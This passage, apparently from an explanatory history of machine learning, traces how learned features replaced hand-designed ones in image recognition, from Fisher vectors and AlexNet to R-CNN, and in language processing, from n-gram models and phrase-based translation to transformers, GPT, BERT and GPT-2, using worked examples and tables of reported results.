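Here γ is the probability that the patch belongs to that Gaussian. G₁ measures how far the image's patches lie from the mean, and G₂ measures whether they are more spread out than usual. For example, with a single Gaussian of mean 10 and standard deviation 2, an image with two patches of values 12 and 14 has G₁ = (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and G₂ = (0 + 3)/(2√2) ≈ 1.06. An image with patches of values 8 and 6 has G₁ = −1.5 and G₂ ≈ 1.06. A bag of words with a one-word vocabulary would record a count of two for both images.

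Sánchez and colleagues reduced each descriptor from 128 numbers to 64, keeping the combinations that vary most, and used 256 Gaussians. This gives a Fisher vector of 2 × 64 × 256 = 32,768 numbers. To keep rough information about position, they used spatial pooling, computing one Fisher vector for the whole image and one each for its top, middle and bottom, then joining the four into a list of 131,072 numbers. A linear support vector machine for each category then scores the list, and the category with the highest score is the prediction.

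Small design decisions made a large difference. Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of about 10,000 images in 20 categories. Results there are usually reported as *mean average precision* (mAP). Precision is the share of a program's answers that are correct. Average precision averages this as the program lowers its threshold and returns more answers, and mAP is the mean over categories. With SIFT, a basic Fisher vector scored 49.6%. Replacing each number in the vector with the square root of its absolute value, with the original sign, raised this to 57.9%. Adding length normalisation and the horizontal stripes raised it to 61.8%. Their best bag of words, with about 32,000 words, reached 56.7%.

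| Step | What people chose | What the program learned |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | The whole formula | Nothing |
| Reduction to 64 numbers | The number 64 | Which combinations to keep, from unlabelled patches |
| Vocabulary | 256 Gaussians | Their shares, means and spreads, from unlabelled patches |
| Pooling | The stripes, the square root, the normalisation | Nothing |
| Classifier | Its linear form | 131,072 weights per category, from labelled images |

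So the pipeline was partly learned, but the labels influenced only the last step. If the classifier confused leopards with jaguars, training could change the weights on the existing features but not what the descriptors measured. The whole pipeline took about two hours on one processor for PASCAL VOC 2007, with about 2% of that time spent training the classifiers.

### Finding objects with deformable parts

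Detection is harder than classification because the program must also draw a box around each object. Around 2010 the leading method was the *deformable part model* by Pedro Felzenszwalb and his colleagues, which works on HOG features. It has one linear filter for the outline of the whole object and several smaller filters for parts, such as the wheels of a car, at twice the resolution. The program slides the outline filter over the image at many scales. At each position, it places every part where the part's filter score is highest after subtracting a penalty that grows with the distance from the part's usual place. If a wheel filter scores 2.0 at its usual place and 3.5 one cell to the left, and the penalty for moving one cell is 0.5, the program puts the wheel on the left and adds 3.0 to the total. People labelled only whole objects in the training images, so training alternates between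 guessing where the parts are and updating the filters. The model learns the filters and penalties, but people designed the HOG features and the arrangement of one outline with movable parts.

### The ImageNet results

In 2006 Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist now at Stanford, began to assemble a dataset with images for every English noun. Her team collected pictures from the web and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label them (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). The ImageNet challenge used part of this collection and had 1.46 million images, compared with about 20,000 in the 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC.

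| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and partners, winner | SIFT and LBP (a descriptor that records which neighbours of a pixel are brighter), two coding schemes, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe, winner | Compressed Fisher vectors, linear support vector machines | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Tokyo, runner-up | Fisher vectors from several descriptors, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
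| 2012 | University of Toronto, winner | AlexNet, a convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai, winner | Several large convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google, winner | GoogLeNet, a deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft Research, winner | ResNet, up to 152 layers, several networks averaged | 3.6% |

The best hand-designed features of 2012 did no better than those of 2011, although the comparison is not exact because the organisers replaced some categories between years. A cleaner comparison uses the 2010 test images, whose labels the organisers later released. On these images, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) reports an error of 25.7% for the best published Fisher vector system and 17.0% for AlexNet.

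Many accounts give AlexNet's winning error as 15.3%. The team reached that figure by averaging seven networks, two of them pretrained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. With only the challenge's data, an average of five networks had an error of 16.4%, and a single network had an error of 18.2% on the validation images. The runner-up also combined several classifiers, so this advantage was not unique to neural networks.

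Russakovsky and colleagues counted 24 teams in the 2013 ImageNet challenge, compared with 21 in the previous three years combined. Accuracy then improved mainly through new network designs. The 2014 runner-up, a team from Oxford, reached 7.3% error with networks of up to 19 layers. Adding still more layers had tended to increase even the training error. ResNet, by Kaiming He and colleagues, avoided this by having each block of layers compute a correction F(x) to its input x and output x + F(x). A block that isn't needed can learn to set F(x) to zero and pass its input on unchanged.

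### Inside AlexNet

AlexNet takes a 224 × 224 colour image and has eight layers with weights. The last layer produces a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

| Layer | Contents | Output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels, moving 4 pixels at a time | 55 × 55 × 96 | 35,000 |
| 2 | 256 filters of 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,000 |
| 3 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,000 |
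| 4 | 384 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 664,000 |
| 5 | 256 filters of 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 443,000 |
| 6 | Fully connected | 4,096 | 37.8 million |
| 7 | Fully connected | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8 | Fully connected | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

Pooling follows layers 1, 2 and 5. The network has about 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5. The five convolutional layers hold only about 4% of them, but removing any one of these layers made the results worse. Removing a middle layer raised top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first answer is wrong, by about two percentage points.

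Krizhevsky and colleagues considered the ReLU the most important of their design choices. Earlier networks mostly used S-shaped functions, whose slopes shrink to almost nothing for large inputs, which slows training. In a test on a smaller dataset, a four-layer network reached a training error of 25% six times faster with ReLUs than with an S-shaped function.

Overfitting, or memorising the training images, was a serious risk. A label that names one of 1,000 categories supplies about 10 bits of information, so 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, far fewer than the number of parameters. The team used two main remedies. *Data augmentation* creates altered copies of the training images that keep their labels. The program cut random 224 × 224 crops from 256 × 256 images and mirrored half of them, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 variants of each image, and it also shifted the colours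 slightly. *Dropout* switches off each unit in layers 6 and 7 with a probability of one half each time the network processes a training image, so no unit can rely on particular other units being present. At test time all the units are on and the network halves their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps, but without it the network overfitted substantially.

Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times and took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs) with 3 gigabytes of memory each. GPUs were built for video games, but they also suit neural networks because they perform many multiplications in parallel. The whole network did not fit on one GPU, so Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers. According to Hsu, the computer was in his bedroom at his parents' house, and he spent about a year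 adjusting the network and retraining it.

The paper reports how much several of the choices contributed, in percentage points of error:

| Change | Fall in top-1 error | Fall in top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Second GPU, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Normalising each unit's output by those of neighbouring filters | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping the pooling regions | 0.4 | 0.3 |
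| Shifting colours during training | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging the answers for ten crops of each test image | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Averaging five networks instead of using one | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Pretraining on 15 million images, with one extra layer | 1.7 | 1.6 |

None of these comes close to explaining AlexNet's lead over Fisher vectors. On the 2010 test images, a single AlexNet without the ten crops had an error of 18.3%, against 25.7% for Fisher vectors. Sánchez and colleagues pointed out that they had not augmented their training images as AlexNet's creators did, so augmentation may explain some of the gap. The table also leaves out the two factors that the field came to credit most, the size of the labelled dataset and the amount of computation. Krizhevsky and colleagues did not report results for the same network trained on a tenth of the images.

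### What the sceptics asked for

Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, was among the doubters. In Communications of the ACM, he recalls telling Hinton that neural networks would have to succeed on the real-world datasets vision researchers used. This was a reasonable demand. A year before AlexNet, DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image recognition contests, but the datasets were smaller and the wins persuaded few people.

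ImageNet met the demand, but the argument continued at the workshop in Florence in October 2012, where Krizhevsky presented the results. Malik remembers three doubts. Success at naming the main object in a picture might not carry over to other tasks, such as detection. The result might be too fragile for other groups to reproduce. And gradient descent might still end in a poor local minimum.

The 2013 challenge largely settled the question of reproducibility, since many of the new convolutional networks beat AlexNet. Malik's own group took on detection. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, presented a system called R-CNN, which works in four steps:

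1. A designed algorithm called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object.
2. The program stretches or squeezes each region to 227 × 227 pixels.
3. A network with AlexNet's architecture, already trained on ImageNet, turns each region into 4,096 features.
4. A linear support vector machine for each category scores the features.

Because PASCAL VOC was too small to train the network from scratch, Girshick and colleagues trained it on ImageNet first and then *fine-tuned* it, meaning that they continued training on the PASCAL images with smaller steps. These are their results on the 2007 test images:

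| System | mAP |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model with HOG | 33.7% |
| Deformable part model with features learned by sparse coding instead of HOG | 34.3% |
| R-CNN, network trained only on ImageNet | 46.2% |
| R-CNN, fine-tuned on PASCAL | 54.2% |
| The same, with a learned correction to the boxes | 58.5% |
| The same, with a 16-layer network in place of AlexNet's | 66.0% |

The third row is the most direct evidence of generality. The network had never seen a PASCAL image or been trained to locate objects, but its features beat the part model by more than 12 points. The second row shows that learning features is not enough by itself, since a shallow set of learned features barely improved on HOG.

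A comparison on the 2010 edition of PASCAL isolates the effect of the features. A group in Amsterdam had used the same selective search regions with SIFT descriptors, spatial pooling and a kernel support vector machine, and scored 35.1%. R-CNN scored 50.2% without the box correction, using about 4,000 features per region compared with 360,000 for the Amsterdam system. The 2013 winner of the ImageNet detection contest still used designed colour descriptors, combined with a network that adjusted the scores. It reached 22.6%, and R-CNN later scored 31.4% on the same test.

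Researchers did not resolve the doubt about local minima theoretically in those years. Malik wrote that there was still no convincing proof that gradient descent would work reliably, but that there was a great deal of evidence from students and companies that it did in many different settings.

### What the filters look like, and what people still chose

When displayed as images, many of the filters in AlexNet's first layer look like stripes at a particular angle and width, and others look like coloured blobs. The network learned such filters in every run, whatever its random starting weights. They resemble the designed features quite closely, because SIFT and HOG also begin by measuring brightness changes in different directions, and Sánchez and colleagues added a separate colour descriptor.

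The later layers have less of a counterpart in the older pipeline. To see what a unit in the fifth layer responds to, Girshick and colleagues ran about 10 million image regions through the network and looked at the ones that activated that unit most. One unit responded to human faces, another to text, and another to both dog faces and arrays of dots. The older pipeline went almost directly from edge directions to a summary of the whole image, with no intermediate step that could be trained on the labels.

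People still made many of the decisions. They set the number of layers, the filter sizes, the pooling, the dropout probability and the constants in the normalisation formula, and Krizhevsky lowered the step size by hand three times during training. They also chose convolution, which has assumptions built in, and they mirrored the training images on the assumption that this doesn't change what an image shows. Krizhevsky and colleagues say that a network for this task needs a lot of prior knowledge because even ImageNet is too small to specify the problem fully. They also argue that methods designed by hand "do not scale as well" as general learning procedures. These claims are compatible because their prior knowledge took the form of a few broad assumptions about images, and the rest came from the data. People had supplied much of that too, by labelling the images one at a time, and Krizhevsky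 and colleagues call Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient.

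## Language processing: from n-gram counts and feature templates to pretrained transformers

Until the 1980s, most programs that handled language followed rules written by linguists and programmers. Statistical methods replaced these rules, first in speech recognition and by the late 1990s in most of the field, but people still designed the features. Neural networks then replaced the hand-designed features between about 2003 and 2018. Current models far exceed most of the historical scores below.

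### Predicting words by counting

An *n-gram model* predicts the next word from the previous n − 1 words, so a bigram model uses one previous word and a trigram model uses two. Andrei Markov used this approach in 1913 on the vowels and consonants of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, and Claude Shannon applied it to English words in 1948. From 1956, Noam Chomsky argued that no such model could account for human grammar. According to Jurafsky and Martin, his arguments led many computational linguists to ignore statistical models for decades.

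Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University revived n-grams for speech recognition in the 1970s. A recogniser has to choose between word sequences that sound alike, such as "back soonish" and "bassoon dish", so it needs an estimate of which is more probable. Jelinek's group introduced the terms "language model" and "perplexity".

Training consists of counting. Jurafsky and Martin use 9,332 questions that people put to a restaurant guide in Berkeley. The word "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the probability of "to" after "want" is 608/927, or 0.66. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of such fractions:

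| Step in "i want chinese food" | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "i" begins the sentence | | 0.25 |
| "want" after "i" | 827 of 2,533 | 0.33 |
| "chinese" after "want" | 6 of 927 | 0.0065 |
| "food" after "chinese" | 82 of 158 | 0.52 |
| The sentence ends after "food" | | 0.68 |

The product is about 0.00019. For "i want english food" it is 0.00003, about a sixth as large. The difference reflects what people in Berkeley liked to eat.

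In the same collection "to" never follows "lunch", so the model gives "i want lunch to go" a probability of zero. Such gaps are unavoidable, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ trigrams and a text of a billion words can contain at most a billion of them, or 0.0008%. Longer contexts make this worse. In a 4-gram model of Shakespeare's works, only six words can follow "It cannot be", because no others follow it in the text.

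*Smoothing* moves some probability from the sequences that occurred to those that did not. The simplest method adds one to every count. "To" after "lunch" then has a probability of 1/(341 + 1,446) ≈ 0.0006, where 341 is the count of "lunch" and 1,446 is the number of different words. But the probability of "to" after "want" drops from 0.66 to 0.26, because there are so many zeros to fill. *Interpolation* works better. It takes a weighted average of the trigram, bigram and single-word estimates:

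P = λ₃ × P(word | last two words) + λ₂ × P(word | last word) + λ₁ × P(word)

If the three estimates are 0, 0.02 and 0.001, and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.0061. The weights are set using a separate piece of text. Kneser-Ney smoothing, the standard method by about 2000, also changes how the estimates from shorter contexts are calculated. "Francisco" is a fairly common word, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor guess after anything else. Kneser-Ney therefore counts how many different words "Francisco" follows instead of how often it occurs.

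Jurafsky and Martin trained n-gram models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and measured their perplexity on other articles, which was 962 for unigrams, 170 for bigrams and 109 for trigrams. N-gram models have little built-in linguistic knowledge, yet they were hard to outperform, and they improved as researchers added text.

### Translation as a weighted sum

Around 1990, Jelinek's colleagues at IBM applied the same approach to translation, using the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. To translate a foreign sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of P(e) × P(f | e). An n-gram model supplied P(e), which favoured fluent English, and a translation model estimated from the paired texts supplied P(f | e), which favoured English that matched the original.

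The early IBM models translated word by word. Phrase-based systems, which dominated the 2000s, translate short sequences. Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, compared ways to build the table of phrases. Their best method has three steps:

1. A program links each word in a sentence to its likely counterpart in the translation.
2. It collects every pair of sequences whose words link only to each other.
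3. It divides the count of each pair by the count of its English side, which gives the probability of the foreign phrase.

From 320,000 pairs of German and English sentences, this produced about 3 million phrase pairs of up to four words. Phrases of up to three words worked just as well. Koehn and colleagues also tried keeping only grammatical units, such as noun phrases, but this linguistic filter removed over 80% of the phrase pairs and made the translations worse. It would exclude, for example, the pairing of the German "es gibt" (literally "it gives") with "there is", because neither phrase is a grammatical unit.

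The product of two probabilities was soon too restrictive. Taking logarithms turns it into a sum, and Och and Ney (2002), in *Discriminative Training and Maximum Entropy Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, generalised the sum to any number of features:

score(e, f) = λ₁h₁(e, f) + λ₂h₂(e, f) + … + λₘhₘ(e, f)

Each h is a number that a person has decided to compute from the two sentences, and training sets the weights λ. The IBM formula is the special case with two features and both weights equal to 1. This invented example scores two translations of "es gibt ein Problem":

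| Feature | Weight | "there is a problem" | "it gives a problem" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability from the phrase table | 1.0 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Log probability from the language model | 0.8 | −5.0 | −9.0 |
| Number of English words | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | | −4.4 | −7.2 |

The phrase table gives the literal version a slightly higher score, but the language model's score outweighs that difference. The total score includes a word count because each additional word lowers the language model's probability, and without the count the program tends to produce sentences that are too short.

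Och and Ney tested the idea on German conversations about appointments and travel. They measured quality partly with *BLEU*, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its one- to four-word sequences also occur in human translations of the same sentence. With four features and all weights equal to 1, the score was 43.9. Learning the weights raised it to 49.7, and adding the word count as a feature raised it to 54.1. A second language model and a conventional dictionary together added only about one more point. The test had just 251 sentences, but the method became standard, and much of the work of improving a translation system became inventing new features.

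### Feature templates for taggers and parsers

A *part-of-speech tagger* labels each word as a plural noun, an adverb and so on. Statistical taggers from the mid-1990s on had thousands of features, but nobody wrote them one by one. People wrote *templates* with blanks, and a program filled in the blanks from the training text. For "rising" in "Prices are rising fast", typical templates produce the following:

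| Template | Feature for "rising" |
|---|---|
| The word is X | The word is "rising" |
| A rare word ends in X (up to four letters) | It ends in "g", "ng", "ing" and "sing" |
| A rare word contains a capital, a digit or a hyphen | None of these |
| The previous tag is X | Present-tense verb |
| The previous two tags are X and Y | Plural noun, present-tense verb |
| The next word is X | The next word is "fast" |

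Training gives a weight to each combination of feature and tag. Suppose the ending "ing" has weight 1.5 for the tag "present participle" and 0.5 for "noun", and a preceding present-tense verb has weights 1.0 and −0.5 for the same two tags. The totals are 2.5 and 0. The tagger raises e to each total and divides by the sum of the results, which gives the participle a probability of e²·⁵/(e²·⁵ + e⁰) = 0.92. A well-known tagger from 2003 labelled 97.24% of words correctly, but it labelled every word correctly in only 56% of sentences.

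Parsers, which work out the grammatical structure of a sentence as a tree, used the output of taggers as features. Programs for *semantic role labelling*, which identify who did what to whom, used the trees. Their features included the path through the tree from a word to the verb, whether the word comes before or after the verb, and whether the sentence is active or passive. The best such program in 2005 used six trees per sentence from two different parsers. In *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011) noticed that the harder of their four tasks had more engineered features. They thought this was a bad sign for tasks that require real understanding.

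### Word vectors

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, identified a weakness of n-gram models that smoothing cannot fix. If the training text contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom", then "A dog was running in a room" should become more probable, because the corresponding words play similar roles. But the sentences share no two-word sequence, and an n-gram model treats "cat" and "dog" as no more alike than "cat" and "of".

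Their network gives each word a list of numbers, its *word vector* or *embedding*, and learns these numbers along with its other parameters. To predict a word, it looks up the vectors of the previous few words, joins them into one long list, and passes the list through a hidden layer. An output layer computes a score for every word in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities as the tagger does. If training moves the vectors for "cat" and "dog" close together, what the network learns about one largely applies to the other.

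"A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" (Bengio et al., 2003) ran its largest experiment on Associated Press news, with a vocabulary of 17,964 words and a network that looked at the five previous words. There are about 3 × 10²⁵ possible six-word sequences, but the network had only about 12 million parameters. It was slow to train because it had to score the entire vocabulary at every step, whereas an n-gram model can look up the probability of a single word. This scoring accounted for 99.7% of the computation, and training on 14 million words took three weeks on 40 processors.

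These are their results on the Brown corpus, a varied collection of English texts, with 800,000 words for training:

| Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Interpolated trigram | 336 |
| Kneser-Ney, up to five words | 321 |
| N-gram with 500 automatically formed word classes | 312 |
| Neural network | 276 |
| Neural network averaged with the interpolated trigram | 252 |

The averaged model reduced perplexity by 19% compared with the best n-gram model, and the network alone by 12%. Increasing the context from two words to four improved the network but hardly helped the n-gram models. On the much larger Associated Press corpus, the averaged model reduced perplexity by only 7%, from 117 to 109. This does not show that more data favours n-grams, because the corpora differ in more than size and the network went through the news text only five times. The smaller gain does help explain why few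 researchers were willing to spend three weeks training a neural network.

### Collobert and colleagues: almost from scratch

In "Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch", Collobert and colleagues wanted one network design that would handle four tasks without task-specific features: part-of-speech tagging, *chunking* (dividing a sentence into short phrases), *named entity recognition* (finding the names of people, places and organisations) and semantic role labelling. The title includes "almost" because the input was each word in lower case plus a feature recording its capitalisation.

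Tagging scores are the percentage of words with the correct label. The other scores are F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, the share of the correct answers that the program finds.

| System | Tagging | Chunking | Named entities | Semantic roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems with designed features | 97.24 | 94.29 | 89.31 | 77.92 |
| Network, labelled data only | 96.37 | 90.33 | 81.47 | 70.99 |
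| Network with word vectors from unlabelled text | 97.20 | 93.63 | 88.67 | 74.15 |
| The same, with some designed features added back | 97.29 | 94.32 | 89.59 | 76.06 |

With labelled data alone, the network scored below the benchmark systems on every task. Most of its parameters were in the word vectors, which had 50 numbers for each of 100,000 words, while the labelled texts had only between 200,000 and 950,000 words. About 15% of the words in the vocabulary account for 90% of the text, so training hardly changed the vectors of the rest. The nearest neighbours of "France" among the trained vectors included "persuade" and "blackstock".

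They then trained a separate network, without labels, on 852 million words of Wikipedia and Reuters news. It took eleven words at a time as input and learned to score the real sequence higher than a copy with a different word in the middle. For a real sequence with score s and an altered one with score s′, the loss is 1 − s + s′, or zero if s exceeds s′ by at least 1. After seven weeks of training, the word vectors nearest to "France" were now those for Austria, Belgium and Germany. Starting the task networks from these vectors closed most of the gap (third row).

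In a section titled "The Temptation", Collobert and colleagues put designed features back. They gave the tagger the last two letters of each word, the chunker part-of-speech tags, and the name finder a list of 8,000 known names. With these additions, each scored slightly above the older system for its task. For semantic roles, they added a parse tree from an existing parser, but the network still scored below the older system. The comparison also left out some stronger systems, including a tagger that scored 97.33% and a chunker that scored 95.23%. So by 2011, learned features had roughly caught up on the easier tasks, with some help from designed ones. The network's most obvious advantage was speed, as it tagged the test text in 4 seconds while the older tagger took 64.

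Collobert and colleagues anticipated the objection that the field had painfully learned to write features and would now have to learn to train large networks instead. They replied that researchers learn little about language in general from features built for one task. They also pointed out that neural networks were twenty years old and that the change had come in hardware. If they had started training their larger language model ten years earlier on a computer of the time, the training would only just have been finishing.

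Neural networks had already begun to change speech recognition. A recogniser's *acoustic model* estimates which speech sound a short slice of a recording contains, and the standard method used mixtures of bell curves. In 2009, Abdel-rahman Mohamed, George Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton at Toronto outperformed it with a deep neural network on a small benchmark of sentences read aloud. In 2011, researchers at Microsoft used one to reduce the word error rate on telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. In 2012, the Toronto group, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported similar gains on several large datasets. But the networks still took hand-designed summaries of the sound as input, and an n-gram model still helped choose the words.

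In 2013, Tomáš Mikolov and his colleagues at Google made word vectors faster to train with a method called *word2vec*. It drops the hidden layer and avoids scoring the whole vocabulary. For each word w and nearby word c, training raises the dot product of their vectors, w·c, and lowers the dot products of w with a few randomly chosen words. One version learned vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day. The vectors captured some relations between words, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near that of "queen". Researchers soon used such vectors alongside or in place of hand-designed word features. However, each word has only one vector, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan".

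### Neural translation

Translation was the first major text application to switch completely to neural networks. In 2014, researchers at Google and at Bengio's laboratory in Montreal built *sequence-to-sequence* networks, which learn to map one sentence to another. These networks were *recurrent*, meaning that they read one word at a time and carried a list of numbers, the *state*, from each word to the next. An *encoder* network read the source sentence, and a *decoder* produced the translation word by word. In the original design, the decoder received only the encoder's final state, so a fixed number of values had to represent the whole sentence, and the networks translated long sentences less well.

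Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio solved this with *attention*. The encoder keeps a vector for every source word. Before producing each output word, the decoder scores each vector against its current state, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the vectors. When producing "problem", it can put most of the weight on "Problem". Phrase-based systems needed a separate program to link words with their translations, but this model learns the links as it trains to translate.

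Google put such a system into service in 2016. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe an encoder and a decoder with eight layers each. The network splits rare words into pieces, so that "feud" becomes "fe" and "ud", and needs no special treatment for words outside its vocabulary. Raters fluent in both languages scored translations of 500 sentences per language pair from 0 ("completely nonsense") to 6 ("perfect"):

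| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of the gap to humans closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

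Wu and colleagues summarise this as 60% fewer translation errors. The figure is based on the last column, which measures how much of the gap between the old system's score and the human translators' score the neural system closed, rather than on a count of mistakes. The test sentences were also short and out of context. Even so, the neural system scored higher in all six directions than the production system it replaced, which was the product of many years of work.

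One experiment showed that a higher automatic score does not always bring higher human ratings. Google's researchers trained the English-to-French system further to increase BLEU directly, and the score rose from 40.4 to 41.2, but the raters' average went from 4.46 to 4.44. They left this step out of the experiments on Google's own data. They also still designed parts of the system by hand, including a correction for sentence length and a penalty for leaving source words untranslated, both used in the search for the best output.

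### The transformer

Recurrent networks are a poor match for graphics processors (GPUs), which can perform thousands of multiplications at once, because a network that reads a sentence word by word can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth. Wu and colleagues spread the layers of each copy of their network over eight processors. They wanted every encoder layer to read the sentence in both directions, but did this only in the bottom layer, because otherwise each layer would have had to wait for the one below to finish and only two processors could have worked in parallel. Training a basic English-to-French system took about six days on 96 GPUs.

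Ashish Vaswani and his colleagues at Google removed the recurrence in 2017. In their *transformer*, each word looks directly at the other words through attention. From the current vector of each word, the network computes three new vectors by multiplying it by three tables of learned weights: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. If the rows of the matrices Q, K and V contain these vectors for all the words, and d is the number of entries in a key, then

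Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each entry of QKᵀ is the match between one query and one key, computed by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. Dividing by √d keeps the matches from growing with d, the number of entries in each vector. *Softmax* then raises e to each number and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, as the tagger does with its totals. The output for each word is the average of the values, weighted by the numbers in that word's row.

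Take the word "it" in "the cat slept because it was tired", with keys of four numbers, so √d = 2. For simplicity, the example has only three words to attend to and uses invented numbers:

| Word | Query of "it" × key of the word | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| slept | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| it | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.09 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1) = (0.91, 0.33), so the new vector for "it" contains mostly information from "cat". The tables of weights come from training, and nobody programs in a rule that pronouns refer to nouns.

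A transformer layer runs several such attention steps side by side, each with its own tables, and then passes every word's vector through a small network with one hidden layer. Each of these two steps adds its result to its input, like the blocks in ResNet. Attention ignores word order, so the network also adds a vector for each position in the sentence to the vector of the word there. In a language model, each word can attend only to itself and earlier words, because the model is trained to predict the words that follow.

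The attention formula consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, which suit GPUs. A recurrent layer needs a thousand sequential steps to process a thousand words, while an attention layer processes them all at once. During training, a transformer can therefore predict every word of a passage at the same time. However, a thousand words form a million pairs, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the passage's length. When generating text, the model still has to produce one word at a time.

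On a public English-to-German test, the transformer had a BLEU score of 28.4, compared with 26.3 for an ensemble of eight of Google's recurrent networks. The largest version trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs. Wu and colleagues used 96 older GPUs, so comparing GPU counts overstates the reduction in computation, but the reduction was still large.

### Pretraining: GPT, BERT and GPT-2

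Word vectors learned from unlabelled text transferred only one layer of a network to a new task. In 2018, researchers began to transfer the whole network. Vision researchers had done this with networks trained on ImageNet since 2013, but language networks could be trained without labels because the next word in any text serves as the correct answer.

OpenAI's GPT, from June 2018, was a transformer with 117 million parameters. OpenAI first trained it to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it on each of 12 tasks, adding little more than a final linear layer. GPT improved on the best published results in 9 of the 12. On RACE, a set of questions from English exams in Chinese schools, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.0%.

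Google's BERT, from October 2018, had up to 340 million parameters. Instead of predicting the next word, it was trained to predict the roughly 15% of words hidden in a text, so it could use the words on both sides. It is therefore better suited to understanding a text than to writing one. GLUE is a benchmark that averages scores on nine tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT had raised the best GLUE score from 68.9 to 72.8, and BERT raised it to 80.5. BERT also scored 92.8 on the named entity test that Collobert and colleagues had used, without a list of names.

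OpenAI's GPT-2, from February 2019, returned to next-word prediction with 1.5 billion parameters and text from 8 million web pages. This time the researchers skipped fine-tuning and gave the model each task as text to continue. For a summary, they added "TL;DR:" after an article. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage that makes sense only in its wider context, accuracy rose from 19% to 53%. The other results were uneven, with summaries barely better than three random sentences from the article and poor translations. But a single model could now attempt all of these tasks without being trained for them, and OpenAI followed it with the much larger GPT-3 in 2020.

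The Penn Treebank, a set of *Wall Street Journal* articles, allows a comparison across the whole period:

| Year | Model | Test perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Five-word n-gram model, Kneser-Ney smoothing | 141 | 4.95 |
| 2012 | Recurrent network | 125 | 4.83 |
| 2014 | Larger recurrent network (LSTM) with dropout | 78 | 4.36 |
| 2017 | LSTM with further measures against overfitting | 57 | 4.05 |
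| 2019 | GPT-2, without training on the benchmark | 36 | 3.58 |

The first four models learned from the same text of about 930,000 words and used the same 10,000-word vocabulary, so the differences in their results come from the method. GPT-2 splits text differently and learned from thousands of times as much text, so its result reflects differences in method, size and data.

### Why language changed later than vision

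Most vision researchers accepted neural networks within about a year of AlexNet. In language processing, a neural model beat n-gram models on a fair test in 2003, but hand-engineered features remained common for more than a decade afterward.

Part of the reason is the raw input. Similar shades of grey have similar numerical values before any learning, and the same edges occur in every photograph. But a word's position in a dictionary is unrelated to its meaning, so a network has to learn a vector for each word, and most words are rare. Designed features also worked relatively well in language. In 2012, the best vision system without a neural network had a top-5 error of 26%, while taggers had labelled 97% of words correctly for years, which left little room for a large improvement.

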